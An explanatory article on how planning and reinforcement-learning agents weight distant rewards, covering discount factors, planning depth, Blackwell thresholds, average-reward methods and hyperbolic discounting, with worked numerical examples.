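# How planning agents weight distant outcomes, and whether they are myopic

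## What it means for an agent to weight the future

A planning agent is a program that chooses its actions by predicting their results. Examples include a chess engine, a robot controller that simulates its next few movements and, in a looser sense, a language model that writes out a plan before it edits a file. Many of an action's results come late, so every planning agent needs a way to weigh late results against early ones. The usual mathematics for this comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

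### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning describes a decision problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule that assigns a number, the reward, to each step. At each step, the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives the reward and moves to the next state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is a partially observable MDP, and the agent has to choose actions based on the history of what it has seen. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

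What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, each with a weight that shrinks with delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no end, and that it favours agents that reach their goals quickly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting can also be interpreted in terms of risk, since an agent with discount factor γ behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step.

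The value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given state. The return from one step equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the agent can improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next state. In this method, called bootstrapping, the value function's own output replaces rewards that the agent has not yet observed or simulated.

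Here, a model is the part of the agent that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. Some agents have a hand-written model, such as the rules of chess, and others learn one from experience. The agent can simulate a sequence of future steps, called a rollout, by feeding each prediction back into the model. In model-based planning, the agent simulates many rollouts from its current state, adds up the predicted rewards in each, and takes the first action of the rollout with the highest total. Many planners then discard the rest of the plan and replan from the next real observation.

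### How far a discount factor reaches

Discount factors are hard to interpret at a glance because a small change can have a large effect. Raising the factor from 0.99 to 0.997 more than triples how far ahead the agent looks. Two conversions make these values easier to interpret.

The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), and this total is the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of steps that carry most of the weight, with about 63% of the total falling inside it when γ is close to 1. The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight has fallen to one half, or ln(0.5)/ln(γ) steps. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses the same definition for the weight of past events. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a general formula for the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight.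 Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, and setting it to 5% gives the last column below.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 998 |

For γ near 1, the half-life is about 69% of the effective horizon, so it matters which of them a source quotes. For example, OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 while training OpenAI Five, a team of neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2. It described this as moving from a half-life of 46 seconds to one of five minutes. The later paper on the system, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead divides the length of a step (0.133 seconds) by 1−γ, which gives more than seven minutes for a γ of 0.9997. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*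 (2023) uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, tied to how deep a planner has to search.

All of these figures assume that the weight falls by the same proportion at every step. Human and animal preferences often instead follow hyperbolic curves, which flatten at long delays (*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, 2019).

### One now or three later

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait and collect a reward of 3 in ten steps, with nothing in between. Taking the 1 is worth 1. Waiting is worth 3γ¹⁰, so waiting wins only if γ is above (1/3)^(1/10), or about 0.896. At γ = 0.9 the 3 is worth 1.05 and waiting barely wins. At 0.99 it is worth 2.71, at 0.997 it is worth 2.91, and no higher value of γ reverses the choice. (A policy that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is Blackwell optimal.)

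If the stated objective has γ = 0.99, the agent should wait for the reward of 3. If it takes the reward of 1 anyway, the later reward could have lost weight in any of four places: the objective the agent actually uses, its planning depth, its forecast, or the signal that trained it.

An agent is myopic when it gives later outcomes less weight in a choice than the stated objective gives them. (Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* uses the word more loosely, for any agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.) An agent whose own discount factor is 0.85 values the later reward of 3 at 0.59, so it takes the earlier reward of 1, even if its predictions and arithmetic are perfect. This choice is myopic if its designers stated an objective with a discount factor of 0.99, but correct if they stated 0.85. Designers may deliberately give an agent a lower discount factor than the objective's. *Mitigating Planner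 Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *POMRL* (2022) both separate the discount factor that measures success from a smaller one that the agent plans with.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows how much the discount factor γ can matter. It compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also gives credit for information. In two of its three tasks, a diagnosis problem and a gambling problem, a good decision requires several observations. At γ = 0.9 the two planners behaved identically, making about six observations in the diagnosis task and two in the gambling task. At γ = 0.99 the information-seeking planner succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points in the diagnosis task and 22 in the gambling task. In the third task, which has a single observation action, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time whatever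 the discount factor.

A short **planning depth** can also make an agent ignore a distant reward. Suppose γ is 0.99 again, but the agent simulates only five steps before it chooses. No rollout reaches the reward of 3, so waiting scores 0 and the agent takes the reward of 1. Similar depths are common. *HaM-World* (2026) gives three steps as the official setting for TD-MPC2, a planner with a learned model. DreamerV3 simulates 15 steps ahead, but only during training. When it acts, it follows its learned policy without simulating.

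A short rollout need not make an agent myopic if a value function estimates the rewards that come after the simulation stops. In the example, an accurate value function would give the state at step five a value of 3 × 0.99⁵, or 2.85. Discounted over the five simulated steps, that comes to 2.71, which is the value of waiting. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a value estimate near the end of its plans for this purpose. The agent then accounts for rewards beyond the rollout only as far as its value function does.

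**The forecast.** This time the rollouts run the full ten steps, but at each step the model wrongly predicts a 10% chance that the path to the 3 breaks off. Over ten steps the predicted chance of reaching the 3 falls to 35%, which lowers its discounted value to 0.95, so the agent takes the 1. An agent with a perfect model and a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, just under the threshold, would make the same choice. The first agent's choice is the simplest case of as-if discounting, behaviour that looks impatient but comes from uncertain forecasts. If the path really did break off one time in ten at each step, taking the 1 would be sound judgement.

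**The training signal.** An agent may also choose without planning, by following a policy that training has shaped. Training then has to solve the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Suppose the training method passes credit back only five steps. Taking the 1 earns credit every time, but waiting earns none because the 3 arrives ten steps later, so the policy drifts towards the 1. This happens even though the objective still has γ at 0.99, and the network may even contain an accurate prediction of the 3 that it doesn't use when choosing. Bootstrapping can get around this problem. Once the value function has learned that the state at step five leads to a 3, training can pass that estimate back to the first step.

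In practice, the objective and the training signal are often hard to separate because the same γ is used for both. The Dota 2 paper treats its horizon as a proxy for how far back the system can assign credit. In its experiment, an agent that had trained with a 180-second horizon continued training with longer ones, up to 6–12 minutes. The win rate rose, with diminishing gains at the longest horizons. This shows that the algorithm could assign credit over thousands of steps, and suggests that the 180-second discount had undervalued things that help to win a game.

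All four agents make the same choice here, and raising γ to see whether an agent starts to wait can mislead. At γ = 1, the agent with the leaky model values waiting at 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or 1.05, so it waits, though its forecast is as bad as before. Changing the size of the later reward is more informative. If that reward is 9 instead of 3, the agent with the low discount factor and the one with the leaky model both wait, because they had only reduced the value they gave it. The agent with five-step rollouts and no value function still takes the 1, however large the later reward is. Retraining the fourth agent with the larger reward would not make it wait either, as long as credit stops after five steps.

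### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. It learns first from a very large body of text, then from examples of good answers and, in most current systems, finally by reinforcement learning.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this last stage fits the MDP. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete, when the model receives a single score, for example for whether its answer to a mathematics problem is right. Much of the response may be intermediate reasoning that the model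 writes before its answer.

To turn such a model into an agent, developers wrap it in a program, the harness, which builds the prompts, runs the tools and feeds the results back. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define the agent as the model plus the harness. The agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reasons in writing, calls a tool (such as a search engine or a command that runs code) and reads the result. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the agent receives a single score between 0 and 1 after the last turn. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) likewise rewards its tool-using and coding agents only for success at the end. Some set-ups add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) allows for in its general formula.

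That formula also has a discount factor strictly below 1, but according to Yang and colleagues, nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to exactly 1. This matters partly because a "step" here may be a single token. At γ = 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response would keep about 0.004% of its weight at the first token, and training would push the model towards short answers. With γ = 1, the final score counts in full however long the response is, so in the example above, a reward of 3 later outweighs a reward of 1 now.

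The objective of a typical language-model agent does not discount later turns within an episode. If the agent neglects them, the likelier causes are its forecasts, how far ahead it reasons, or how training credited its early steps. Outcomes after the episode ends, however, don't count toward the objective unless the score measures them. For example, a coding agent rewarded for whether the tests pass today usually gets nothing for code that is still easy to maintain next year.

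## How the discount factor changes the best policy

Setting γ to 1 works for language-model agents because their episodes end. Continuing tasks, such as running a warehouse or cooling a data centre, have no natural end, so the undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit. A policy that receives a reward of 1 per step and one that receives 2 then both have an infinite return, so they can't be ranked by return. Any γ below 1 makes the sums finite and the policies rankable again, but the choice of γ can also change which policy ranks highest.

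### Why designers discount

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates discounting that belongs to the environment from discounting that the designer adds to make an algorithm work. Discounting belongs to the environment when, for example, money earns interest or something outside the agent's control may end the task. A robot that has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, whatever it does, should therefore use γ = 0.99. But a constant γ describes the risk poorly if the robot's actions affect that chance.

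Where the environment supplies no such rate, designers choose γ themselves, and they keep it mostly for computational reasons. Many algorithms find the value function by repeated sweeps. In each sweep, they replace every state's value with the highest available sum of the next reward and γ times the next state's value. A sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less, a property called contraction. Cutting the error to 1% of its original size takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. At γ = 1, this guarantee no longer holds. A lower γ also makes some training signals less noisy but introduces bias, and designers sometimes lower it because the agent's model is wrong.

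Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small grid-navigation task using Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state. High discount factors slowed learning, and those below about 0.83 led to policies that earned less reward in the long run.

### Four now or one per step for ever

A smaller example shows where such a critical value comes from. Suppose one action pays 4 once and nothing afterwards. The other pays nothing now and then 1 per step for ever. The first is worth 4 at any γ, and the second is worth

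γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.7 the stream of 1s is worth 2.33, so the agent should take the 4. At 0.8 the two are worth the same. The stream is worth 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99, and it remains the better choice at every γ above 0.8. Waiting for the stream is therefore Blackwell optimal, and 0.8 is the Blackwell threshold of this problem. In general, the Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every policy that is optimal for a given γ is also Blackwell optimal.

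In other problems, the best policy changes more than once as γ rises. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example with two options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives a reward of 6 after one step and a penalty of 8 after two, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ². Below γ = 0.25, the first option is best because the 6 is discounted too heavily. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the second is best because the 6 now counts for a lot and the later penalty still counts for little. Above 0.5, the penalty counts for enough to make the first option best again.

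In Grand-Clément and Petrik's example, a third option is worth 1 at exactly γ = 0.75 and less at every other discount factor. Taking the immediate reward of 1 is optimal from 0.5 upwards, but the Blackwell threshold is 0.75, because the third option ties with it there and an algorithm might still return that option. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers often confused these two numbers. They also proved that the better of two policies can change arbitrarily many times, at any chosen discount factors. So even if a designer gets the same policy at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, a different policy may be best at 0.999.

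### Why a threshold exists and how high it can be

The swapping has to stop somewhere short of 1 in any MDP with finitely many states and actions, as the mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1962. A policy's values solve a set of linear equations, v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected reward in each state and P the transition probabilities under that policy. The solution for each state is a rational function of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The difference between two policies' values is a rational function too. In the example above, it is

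γ/(1−γ) − 4 = (5γ − 4)/(1−γ),

which is zero only at γ = 0.8. Unless two policies have identical values, their difference has finitely many zeros. There are also finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state, and these are the only ones that need checking. Some crossing must therefore be the last one before 1, and beyond it the ranking stays fixed.

The last crossing is a root of a polynomial, and Grand-Clément and Petrik observed that γ = 1 is a root of the same polynomial. Number theory gives a minimum distance between two different roots, based on the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients. They used this distance to derive an upper bound on the threshold for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are rational numbers. The bound is extremely loose. For the choice between 4 now and 1 per step, the true threshold is 0.8, but their formula only guarantees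 that it is below 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The bound is mainly of theoretical use, since it shows that an ordinary discounted solver can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time.

A much tighter bound comes from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. Let n be the number of states, W the largest reward in absolute value (all rewards being whole numbers) and M the common denominator of the transition probabilities. An effective horizon longer than

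1 + 4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)

is then always enough, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The example has three states, rewards up to 4 and no randomness, so the formula gives 97 steps, or a γ of about 0.9897.

The term Mⁿ⁻¹ grows exponentially with the number of states, and Allamigeon and colleagues show that some problems need horizons that long. An eight-state version of their construction works like a coin-tossing game. The agent can stay at the start, with no fee and no reward, or pay 1 to begin a run of tosses. Seven heads in a row lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and any tail sends the agent back to the start. Success takes 128 attempts on average, so the expected fees are about 128. At γ = 0.99 the prize is worth only 100 on arrival, so the best policy is never to play. Playing becomes worthwhile when γ exceeds about 0.993.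 Each extra head required roughly doubles the horizon needed, which exceeds a million steps with 20 heads.

Without randomness, the worst-case horizon grows more slowly. For rewards of fixed size, it still grows faster than any power of the number of states, but more slowly than an exponential. The exact rate is unknown.

### What a γ of 0.99 can miss

Practitioners often set γ to 0.99 out of habit. With this setting, the agent chooses the policy that is best in the long run only if the task's threshold is below 0.99, and practitioners rarely know the threshold. If the one-off payment in the example is K instead of 4, the threshold becomes K/(K+1). For a payment of 100, the threshold is about 0.9901, so an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the single payment to an endless stream of 1s.

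Distance causes the same problem. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can collect a small reward ε at every step where it stands, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. Staying has the higher discounted return whenever ε is greater than γᴴ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent stays if the better place is 459 or more steps away, even though that place pays a hundred times as much per step forever. Denis proves that no fixed γ makes the agent choose the better place in all tasks of this kind. To choose a γ that does so in a given task, the designer has to know the distance and both rewards.

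Denis calls any discount factor below the Blackwell threshold myopic. This assumes the designer wanted the best policy over an unlimited future. If the stated objective itself has γ = 0.99, staying put isn't myopic.

A γ just above the threshold may not help either, because the best policy is then worth barely more than the alternative. Denis tested this on a task with a known threshold of about 0.847, using a learning algorithm that guarantees a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best. With γ just above the threshold and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs settled on the small nearby reward after about 26 billion steps each. With γ at 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.1, all five found the distant reward. The failed runs still met the guarantee because they lost very little discounted reward, even though their loss in reward per step was large and permanent.

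Denis also suggests that a low γ could explain a well-known failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's trained agent drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race, which OpenAI blamed on a faulty reward function. Denis did not test the low-γ explanation against OpenAI's. If circling earned more points than racing over every horizon, no γ would have made the agent finish the race.

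A discount factor of 0.99 can still be a reasonable default for some tasks. The threshold in Dewanto and Gallagher's grid was only about 0.83, and worst-case constructions are a poor guide to typical problems. Designers can't simply set γ from the worst-case bound, though. For ten states, coin-toss probabilities and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formula of Allamigeon and colleagues gives a horizon of nearly a million steps, and learning at such a γ would be very slow. A rough estimate of the task's longest important delay, and of the rewards that compete with the delayed outcome, is a better guide than either the default or the bound.

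### Counting reward per step

Designers can also drop γ and maximise the average reward, also called the gain:

average reward = the limit, as T grows, of (expected total reward over T steps)/T.

In the opening example, taking the 4 gives an average of 0 and waiting gives an average of 1, so waiting wins without any threshold. The drawback is that anything the agent gains or loses in a finite stretch of time doesn't affect the average. A policy that collects 100 and then earns 1 per step ties with a policy that just earns 1 per step. Under Blackwell optimality, the first policy is better because of the extra 100. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward, but the reverse doesn't hold.

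Tasks that end need a small change, because a finished episode yields no further reward and every policy's long-run average would be 0. Dewanto and Gallagher connect the end of each episode to a new start, so that the average covers many repetitions. This favors short episodes as well as high scores, which the designer may or may not want.

A designer who only wants the highest average reward can often use a lower γ than Blackwell optimality requires. In problems without randomness, a horizon proportional to W times n³ is enough. For MDPs in general, *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* (2023) gives a bound on the threshold that is exact for some problems. Evaluating this bound requires knowing the average-optimal policies, as Allamigeon and colleagues note, so it can't help find them. The 2023 paper also gives a weaker bound that is practical to compute for one well-behaved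 class of MDPs.

### When no policy is best everywhere

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that choosing a better γ would not fully fix the problem with discounting in continuing tasks. An optimization problem needs an objective function that gives each candidate a single number. The usual definition of a discounted optimal policy instead requires a policy whose value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. Under this definition, two policies can be impossible to rank because each has a higher value than the other in some states.

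This does no harm when the agent can store a separate action for every state, because at least one policy is then best from every state. Large problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses function approximation, in which a neural network or another formula with limited capacity computes the action from features of the state. Such a formula usually can't represent the policy that is best from every state, and among the policies it can represent, there may be none that beats the others from every state.

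Suppose, for instance, that an agent alternates between rooms A and B, can't tell them apart, and has to press the same button in both. The red button pays 10 in room A and nothing in room B. The blue button pays nothing in A and 11 in B. At γ = 0.8 the values are:

| Policy | Value from room A | Value from room B | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | 27.8 | 22.2 | 5 |
| Always blue | 24.4 | 30.6 | 5.5 |

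Red is better from A and blue is better from B, and any random mixture of the two does worse than red from A and worse than blue from B. So no policy here is best under the discounted definition, while blue is best under average reward. The argument doesn't apply to episodic tasks, which include most language-model training, because the total reward of an episode is already a single number.

One reply is to fix where the agent starts. Dewanto and Gallagher describe how policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly, maximise the expected discounted value over a distribution of starting states. This gives each policy a single number, so the optimization problem is well defined, and the title of the 2019 paper is true only of the every-state definition. Naik and colleagues argue that this objective gives too much weight to the beginning of an agent's life, in states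 it may never see again. In the example, an agent that starts in room A with γ = 0.8 maximises this objective by pressing red for ever, losing half a point per step. The objection matters much more for a system that runs for years than for one that its operators restart every few steps.

Another way to get a single number is to weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there. Both rooms get a weight of one half, so red has a mean value of 25 and blue 27.5. Multiplying these by 1−γ, which is 0.2 here, gives the average rewards, 5 and 5.5. The same relationship holds for every γ, so γ doesn't affect which policy scores higher under this objective.

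Common algorithms such as Q-learning don't maximise that weighted mean. They pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, so γ still affects what they choose. Naik and colleagues give the example of an endlessly repeating loop in which the agent chooses between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. With a low γ, such an algorithm chooses the +1 every time.

A third reply is to push γ towards 1, where discounted value times 1−γ approaches the average reward. In the two-room example, blue becomes better from both rooms once γ exceeds 10/11 (about 0.909). Naik and colleagues answer that the γ required depends on dynamics the agent doesn't know, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. The threshold results of 2023 and 2026 support the first point, but instability has become less of an obstacle.

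### Making long horizons easier to learn

Much of the difficulty at high γ comes from a large constant. For γ near 1, and where the average reward doesn't depend on the starting state, the value of a state s under a policy is approximately

v(s) ≈ (average reward)/(1−γ) + (how much better or worse than average it is to start from s).

The first term is the same in every state and grows without bound as γ approaches 1. For the blue policy at γ = 0.99, the two rooms have values of 547.2 and 552.8. Only differences between values matter for choosing an action, but a network has to learn the 550 the rooms share before it can represent the difference of 5.5 accurately.

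Naik's later paper, *Reward Centering* (2024), removes the constant by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. The values in the two rooms become about −2.8 and +2.8. In a continuing task, subtracting the same constant from every reward lowers every policy's value equally, so the ranking doesn't change. The benefit grows as γ approaches 1. The paper takes average reward as the goal and treats γ as a parameter of the algorithm, as Naik and colleagues had recommended in 2019.

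*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering with several existing algorithms on simulated robots and Atari games. In one set of comparisons, centering raised the reward per step by 10.76% on average. Centering thus makes it easier to learn with a long horizon, but the designer still has to choose its length.

Methods that maximise average reward directly avoid the need to choose a discount factor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents one for tasks written as formal rules about endless behaviour, such as "visit the charging station again and again". The method translates the rule into rewards and learns from a single run without resets. In the paper's benchmarks on continuing tasks, it reliably reached optimal policies, including in cases where earlier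 methods failed. When resets were allowed, it took about as long to train as competing methods.

The guarantee behind such methods requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it leaves for good whatever it does. Discounting doesn't need this condition. The choice between 4 now and 1 per step breaks it, because each action leads to a state with no way back. A planner with an exact model can still compute the policy with the highest average reward. But an agent with only one lifetime to learn in might take the 4 and never find out about the stream of 1s, and a discounted learner would do no better at any γ.

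## Discount curves that are not exponential

Discounting with a single γ fits the choices of people and animals poorly. An extra day's delay matters a lot to them when the reward is due today and hardly at all when it is due in a year. Some reinforcement learning agents now use discount rates that fall with delay in the same way.

### A preference that reverses

The hyperbolic curve gives a reward that arrives after t steps a weight of

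1/(1 + kt),

where k sets how steeply the weight falls at first. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the weight, as a γ of 0.5 would. The step from 10 to 11 removes only 8% of what is left, and the step from 99 to 100 removes 1%. The weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … have no finite sum, so the curve has no effective horizon. In continuing tasks it therefore runs into the same infinite returns as γ = 1.

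The quasi-hyperbolic curve is a simpler variant of the hyperbolic curve. It gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and a reward t steps away a weight of βγᵗ, with β between 0 and 1. The factor β reduces the weight of all delayed rewards by the same proportion, and the rest of the discounting is exponential.

Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can have 10 now or 15 in two steps. The 15 is worth 15/3 = 5, so the agent takes the 10. If both rewards are ten steps further off, the 10 is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the 15 is worth 15/13 = 1.15, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Three steps before the 10 is due, both are worth 2.5, and after that the agent prefers the 10. This switch, caused only by the passage of time, is called a preference reversal.

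A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 also reverses its preference, but only when the 10 becomes available immediately. From ten steps away, it values the 10 at 3.0 and the 15 at 4.1. Once the 10 is immediate, those values are 10 and 6.8. *It will be worth it, in the end* (2026), a study of intertemporal choice (choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later), likewise finds that both curves predict the reversal. An exponential agent never reverses, because moving both rewards ten steps away multiplies both values by γ¹⁰. It always waits if γ is above 0.816 and never waits if γ is below that.

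Preference reversals complicate the definition of myopia. Taking the 10 at step 10 is myopic by the weights the hyperbolic agent had at step 0, but correct by its weights at step 10. A designer who states a hyperbolic objective therefore also has to state the step from which to count delays.

### Which curves keep plans consistent

An agent is time-consistent if it keeps preferring the same plan as time passes, whatever environment it is in. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that, among discount curves that depend only on delay, only exponential ones make an agent time-consistent.

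Let d(t) be the weight an agent gives a reward t steps away. Today, the agent trades off rewards at dates t and t+1 using the ratio d(t+1)/d(t). Tomorrow both dates are one step nearer, so the ratio is d(t)/d(t−1). If the two ratios differ, the agent ranks some pair of rewards one way today and the other way tomorrow. Consistency therefore requires the same ratio γ at every delay, which gives the exponential curve d(t) = γᵗ.

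Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age. They proved that such an agent is time-consistent exactly when its weights at every age are proportional to its original weights for the same dates. The discount curve can have any shape, as long as the weights depend on the date of a reward and not on how far away it is. For example, an agent that counts every reward in full up to step 1,000 and ignores all later ones is time-consistent. So is a language-model agent trained with γ = 1 within an episode.

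An agent that always counts the next H steps in full and ignores later ones is not consistent, because its window moves forward with each step. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can stop and collect a reward at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one waits at the first step because 2/3 is more than 1/2. It waits again at the second because 3/4 is more than 2/3. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

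A planner that searches to a fixed depth and replans at every step has this kind of moving window, unless a value function accounts for rewards beyond it. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often use fixed-depth search and that this seldom seems to cause problems, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this. They also proved that the agent's loss, measured by its first set of weights, is limited by how much the weights change over time. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in γ or cutting off an exponential curve at a very late step, therefore do little harm.

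### Foreseeing the change of mind

Economists call an inconsistent agent naive if it plans as though it will keep to its plan, and sophisticated if it predicts its own reversals and plans around them. In the example with k = 1, a naive agent at step 0 expects to receive the 15 at step 12, but takes the 10 at step 10. A sophisticated agent at step 0 predicts that it will take the 10, so it would give up as much as 1.15 − 0.91 = 0.24 in immediate reward for a device that forces it to wait. The naive agent would give up nothing for the device, because it already expects to wait.

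Lattimore and Hutter treat the sophisticated agent's problem as a game with one player per time step. Each player controls a single action and ranks whole sequences of rewards by its own weights. In their example, the first player can take 4 immediately, or take 1 and pass the decision on. The second player can then take 3 immediately, or take 1 and then 3 at the next step. The first player's weights for the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, and the second player's weights for the last two are 3 and 1.

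| Rewards received | Value to the first player | Value to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive first player passes the decision on, expecting 9, but gets 5 because the second player takes the 3. A sophisticated first player works backwards from the second player's choice and takes the 4, which is worth 8.

The solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Lattimore and Hutter proved that at least one exists under mild conditions, but there may be several with different results. In the growing-reward example, the agent that looks two steps ahead has one equilibrium where it stops at odd steps and gets 1/2, and another where it stops at even steps and gets 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see the multiple equilibria as another reason to choose a consistent discount curve.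 The agent also has to know exactly how its weights will change.

### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

A hyperbolic curve can also arise in an agent that doesn't care about delay. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) starts from the risk that a promised reward never arrives. The hazard rate λ is the risk of losing the reward per unit of time. If λ is known and constant, the chance that the reward survives for t steps is e^(−λt), which gives exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ).

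Now suppose that the hazard is constant but unknown, and that the agent considers low values likelier than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average hazard is then k. The chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible hazards:

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

The curve flattens because a reward that has survived a long delay was probably never at much risk. Its shape depends on what the agent believes about the hazard. If the agent considers every hazard rate between 0 and k equally likely, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Whatever the belief, this is as-if discounting, because the apparent impatience comes from the agent's forecast.

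This explains why the curve is hyperbolic when the agent looks ahead from a single date, but it doesn't explain preference reversals, as Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. An agent that learns from experience becomes more patient the longer the reward survives. In the example with k = 1, ten steps without a loss bring the expected hazard down from 1 to 1/11. The 15 due in two steps is then worth 15/(1 + 2/11) = 12.7, so the agent still waits for it. Its updated weights are its original weights times a constant, which is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. The reversal appears only if the agent goes back to its initial belief about the hazard at every step.

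Dasgupta and Maskin propose that preference reversals come from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. Each day without ripe fruit makes an early crop less likely, and this lowers the expected value of the blackberries further because they are the larger reward. At some point the raspberries become the better choice and the bird should switch. The reversal is good judgement here, although the same instinct can mislead an animal in an unusual situation. The result depends on the odds of early arrival. If the sooner reward were the only one that could arrive early, waiting could make it less attractive.

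Noise in an agent's forecasts can also produce a hyperbolic curve, so a good hyperbolic fit doesn't show whether the agent cares less about later rewards or doubts that they will come. This applies to the good fits researchers have obtained for GPT-4o's choices.

### Learning many horizons at once

Hyperbolic discounting is awkward to use in reinforcement learning because it breaks bootstrapping. No single multiplier can replace γ, since delaying a reward by one more step cuts its weight by half when the delay is short and by 1% when it is long.

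The solution is to build the hyperbola out of exponentials. The average of γᵗ over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(t + 1),

which is the hyperbolic weight for k = 1. (For other values of k, γᵏᵗ takes the place of γᵗ.) The same averaging works for whole value functions, so an agent can learn one for each of many discount factors by ordinary bootstrapping and then average them. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had already modelled an animal as a set of "micro-agents", each with its own γ, whose combined behaviour was hyperbolic.

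The averaging is exact only if all the value functions describe the same policy. If the agent will follow that policy, its values already account for its later reversals, as a sophisticated agent's would. If each value function instead assumes the best later choices for its own γ, the agent is counting on choices it may not make.

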